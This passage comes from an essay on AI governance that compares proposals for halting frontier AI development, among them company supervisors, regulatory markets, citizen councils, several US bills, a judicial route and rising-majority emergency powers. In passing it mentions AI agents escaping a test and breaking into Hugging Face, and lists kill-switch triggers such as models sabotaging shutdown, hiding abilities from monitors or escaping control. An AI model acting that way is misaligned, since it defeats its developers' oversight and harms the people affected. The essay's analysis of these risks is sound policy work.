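*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors, proposes that every developer answer three questions in public, a first step that a company could take next week without anyone else's agreement. Who in the company can stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead? Who outside the company checks it, and what can they do if they disagree? And what will the company do if AI starts building new AI faster than people can check it? A proper answer includes a person's name, a date, a number that outsiders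 can measure and a stop that somebody has used or tested, though a company that has never stopped anything may say so.

They also propose three measures:

- **A named owner for each important decision.** Before acting, the company records the evidence, any objections, who decided and whether anyone can still reverse the decision.
- **A supervisor with the power to stop things.** The supervisor works inside the company but does not report to the chief executive. The power covers starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.
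- **Two clocks.** The company publishes how long it took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to check it. It also commits in advance to finishing certain checks before its next big step.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the clocks might help. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A company could train or release another model during a delay like that.

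The supervisor would change the most, because it could stop training and the company couldn't dismiss it. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but evaluators can only inspect and warn. Rosenbacke and his co-authors compare this unfavourably with bank supervision, where supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can move from questions to warnings to orders. For AI, participating companies would pay into a common fund that an independent body would administer. But a supervisor with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss authority that supervised Credit Suisse had been worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

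To show that small beginnings can work, the paper reviews fifty older ways of letting someone say no, such as quarantine, jury trial, the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. It finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is weak evidence, since the authors chose the examples to illustrate their principles and did not count rules that nobody else copied. They say the examples don't prove that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have something to gain.

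The supervisor's power would at first rest on a contract, which a company could leave just when stopping became expensive. The paper acknowledges this and argues that Congress or another legislature would eventually have to make the arrangement compulsory. It also accepts that someone must watch the supervisor, and someone else must watch that person: "There is no last checker, only the next one." Such a chain can work if each checker has a narrow job, though Hobbes thought the idea absurd. Voters have no part in the chain until a legislature adds them.

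### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments often lack people who understand frontier models, so some proposals would have them use private expertise while keeping public control. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A private regulator could halt a developer if its licence allowed it, but the government could overrule the regulator or revoke its licence.

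Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking the regulators' results. That could work for delivery robots, which have enough minor accidents to show which regulators are doing a poor job. It is harder for catastrophic risks, because a bad regulator might have a perfect record until the first disaster. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a regulator might go out of business if it lost one as a customer, which could make it reluctant to halt that developer's training run.

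Dean Ball, who warned developers in June 2026 that they now needed the government's approval in practice, had proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025. Private bodies would certify developers under government supervision, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model. A certifier could withdraw the certificate of a company that broke the rules but could not stop the company's work.

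Ball's scheme therefore leaves the last word with the developer but increases the penalty for a bad decision. The size of that penalty would depend on how often courts made AI companies pay for misuse. The scheme would also make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to sue, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an ordinary person can make a developer explain itself to someone with power over it.

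### Standards written by the public

Some proposals would involve ordinary people earlier, by having public councils write the standards that models must follow. A council could be a few dozen citizens chosen by lot, who would hear from experts and then agree on rules. They might decide what a model should refuse to help with, or when it should report a user to the police. These are partly questions of value, which Dahl thought experts had no special claim to decide.

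A company that runs such an exercise can drop the recommendations it dislikes, but a legislature could make that harder. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar law for AI could require developers to follow a council's standards or explain publicly why they had not. The council would still be useless in an emergency, because it takes months to deliberate and none of its members could order a company to do anything. It would be best at setting standards for an official to enforce.

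### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three bills would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That is a change from September, when Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also limit state law, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

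The proposals differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on December 3, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. OpenAI's plan for federal law would require testing but would not let the tester block a model, and the developer could release the model if the test missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the testing requirement would be only as strong as the testing agency's staff and tools.

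Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require independent organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These orders could also cover models that a company used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains.

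Companies would have to report some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around a safety control. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government act only on large events. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also counted protection against catastrophe as acceptable if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. The definition gives no guidance on how many cured diseases would justify a small chance of disaster, so someone would have to decide.

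Trahan's November revision sets no binding federal safety standards. It would keep more protective state laws, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding new duties in several areas. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The draft **SAFE AI Act**, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process for companies.

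The draft would give officials a say over the pace of development too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, and Hashim and his co-authors think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. No other serious bill would give a public body so much continuing authority over training. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power would start almost at once. In the meantime, officials could stop a model in a crisis but would lack most of the standards and tests meant to prevent one.

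All three bills do well on the first item of the checklist, since the public would know which department was responsible. They are weaker on independence. The Secretary of Commerce works for the president, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June 2026 letter. A Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could call its model an imminent danger. A court might reject that claim, but probably not before the company had lost weeks of business. A bill could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to show the evidence to a judge within a few days of an emergency order.

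Some members of Congress want to settle more of the question themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, defined roughly as AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could threaten humanity. Companies building advanced AI would have to suspend that work until a new federal department had set safety rules, and executives who broke the law could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. This gives the main decision to elected representatives who can refuse the technology altogether, which is where Lazar and Pascal think it belongs. But the definition would be difficult to apply, because officials would still have to decide when a model that was better than people at many tasks had become better at most of them.

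A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could suggest a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it. That would keep the agency from widening its own powers, but it would also mean waiting for Congress whenever the technology changes.

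### Asking a judge first

In June 2026, shortly before the Commerce Department's letter, Dario Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against officials favouring or punishing particular companies. Anthropic later turned its proposals into a draft bill and privately showed it to members of Congress. To guard against favouritism, the bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending one, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

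The judge could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

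A judge would be harder to draw into a grudge than a cabinet secretary, and the company would get its hearing before the stop instead of months later. But the model would keep running while the judge decided, and the government would have to show that a particular kind of disaster was close, which is difficult when nobody outside the company has used the model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. The June letter supports this, because under Anthropic's draft the department could not have withdrawn Fable 5 with a letter, and the evidence it is known to have had might not have persuaded a judge. Anthropic would say that a fair procedure should work this way. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal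 "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Amodei asked for more on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports a new outline that includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The waiting period has an advantage over most of the other proposals because nobody needs to prove danger or give an order. Every developer would have to stop at the same point. The wait would be useful only if someone spent those days checking the model and had the power to extend it.

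### A kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security final authority in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to cut off users' access to such a system and shut it down.

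The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would be lawful only after one of four things had happened outside "structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the economic damage reached $100 million.
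- The system hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escaped control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to save the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then verify. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not defy an order for long, though the largest developers might.

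The bill names a decision-maker clearly and does fairly well at setting the grounds in advance. Its weakest part is the appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the company would lose. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit, which took about six months to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon designation. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for orders.

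CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access in 1994. The comparison is not very close, because the bill requires companies to be able to stop their own systems and gives the government no access to them. Developers that run models on their own machines can already do this, as Anthropic did in June. But the article also warns that hackers or a dishonest employee might abuse a system-wide shutdown, which would do more damage as power grids and banks came to rely on AI. Foreign customers may also hesitate to buy a service that an American official can turn off.

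The exemption for testing is a more serious problem, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. The government could argue that agents that have broken into another company are no longer in a test. The company could reply that the test was still running, and the agents might remain loose during the dispute. A clearer bill would exempt only misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

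The power to order a shutdown also comes late, because the Secretary could not use it until a covered incident had occurred. A newspaper article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026) presents the switch as a response to an "imminent" risk too, but for credible risks the bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in stages. The actions the bill lists, such as ending users' access, are aimed at systems already running, and it is unclear whether the power to "shut down" a system would cover further training of it. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted a vote before then.

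### Emergency powers that get harder to renew

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed an emergency constitution after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He wanted presidents to be able to act at once but feared that emergency powers would become permanent. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for only a week or two. The legislature would then have to renew the emergency powers every two months, first by a simple majority, then by 60%, then by 70%, and by 80% in every later vote.

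Suppose that Congress adopted this scheme for AI and a president ordered every large training run in the country to stop. If the president could act alone for seven days, each renewal lasted 60 days and absent members counted as voting no, Congress would need these votes:

| Day | Share needed in each house | House votes, of 435 | Senate votes, of 100 | The halt then lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
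| 0 | None; the president acts alone | None | None | Day 7 |
| 7 | More than half | 218 | 51 | Day 67 |
| 67 | 60% | 261 | 60 | Day 127 |
| 127 | 70% | 305 | 70 | Day 187 |
| 187, and every 60 days after | 80% | 348 | 80 | 60 days later |

If 270 representatives and 64 senators supported the halt throughout, they would win the votes on days 7 and 67. On day 127 they would fall 35 votes short in the House and six short in the Senate, so the companies could resume training. From day 187 on, a fairly small minority, either 88 representatives or 21 senators, would have the last word if it wanted to end the halt.

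This reverses American emergency law, under which Congress normally needs two thirds of both houses to end an emergency the president wants to continue. Ackerman would also give the opposition party a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so it could see the government's evidence. That would be valuable for AI, where the case for a halt might rest on secret tests. South Africa already has a milder version of his rule. Its National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60% for any further extension.

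Ackerman was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which people are frightened at first and then calm down. A dangerous model may be just as dangerous after six months, or more so if other developers have caught up. A rule that makes a halt harder to continue would then free the companies while the danger remained. The best reply is that Congress would have about four months to pass an ordinary law with proper standards and a permanent regulator. That law would not need a 70% or 80% majority, though the Senate would usually need 60 votes to end debate on it.

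That reply also reveals a weakness in the scheme. If an ordinary law can set up a permanent regulator, it can also extend the emergency or abolish the rising majorities, since one Congress can repeal what another has enacted. Austin would have called the scheme a principle the legislature made for itself. Only a constitutional amendment could make it binding. Even an ordinary statute would still change the default, so that a halt would end unless Congress acted, and members who wanted to drop the safeguards would have to vote openly to do so.

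### The proposals side by side

| Arrangement | Who has the last word? | What triggers a stop? | Who reviews the decision? | Weakest point on the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | The company | Nothing specified | An auditor the company hires; a board committee | No outsider can reverse a decision |
| Secret pre-release tests | The company, though officials can press it | Unpublished | Nobody formally | Disclosure |
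| Supervisor in each company | The supervisor, while the contract lasts | A listed step, such as a very large training run | An independent body | The company can leave |
| Regulatory markets | The government, through licensed private regulators | Failure to meet the government's targets | The government | Regulators may depend on a few customers |
| Ball's certifiers | The company | Nothing; it can only lose its certificate | The government supervises the certifiers | No power to halt |
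| Public councils | The company, unless a law makes the standards binding | Breach of the council's standards, if binding | Whoever the law chooses | Nobody to give an order |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | Courts, unless Congress limits review | No binding federal standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Lack of approval for release | Courts, unless Congress limits review | Approval comes only at release |
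| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable or immediate danger | Courts, unless Congress limits review | An 18-month wait for most standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Near-term risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage | Higher courts | May be too slow in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four incidents, outside testing | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Timely independent review |
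| Emergency constitution | The president for a week or two, then Congress | An emergency that the president declares | Congress, every two months | Vague grounds for the first order |
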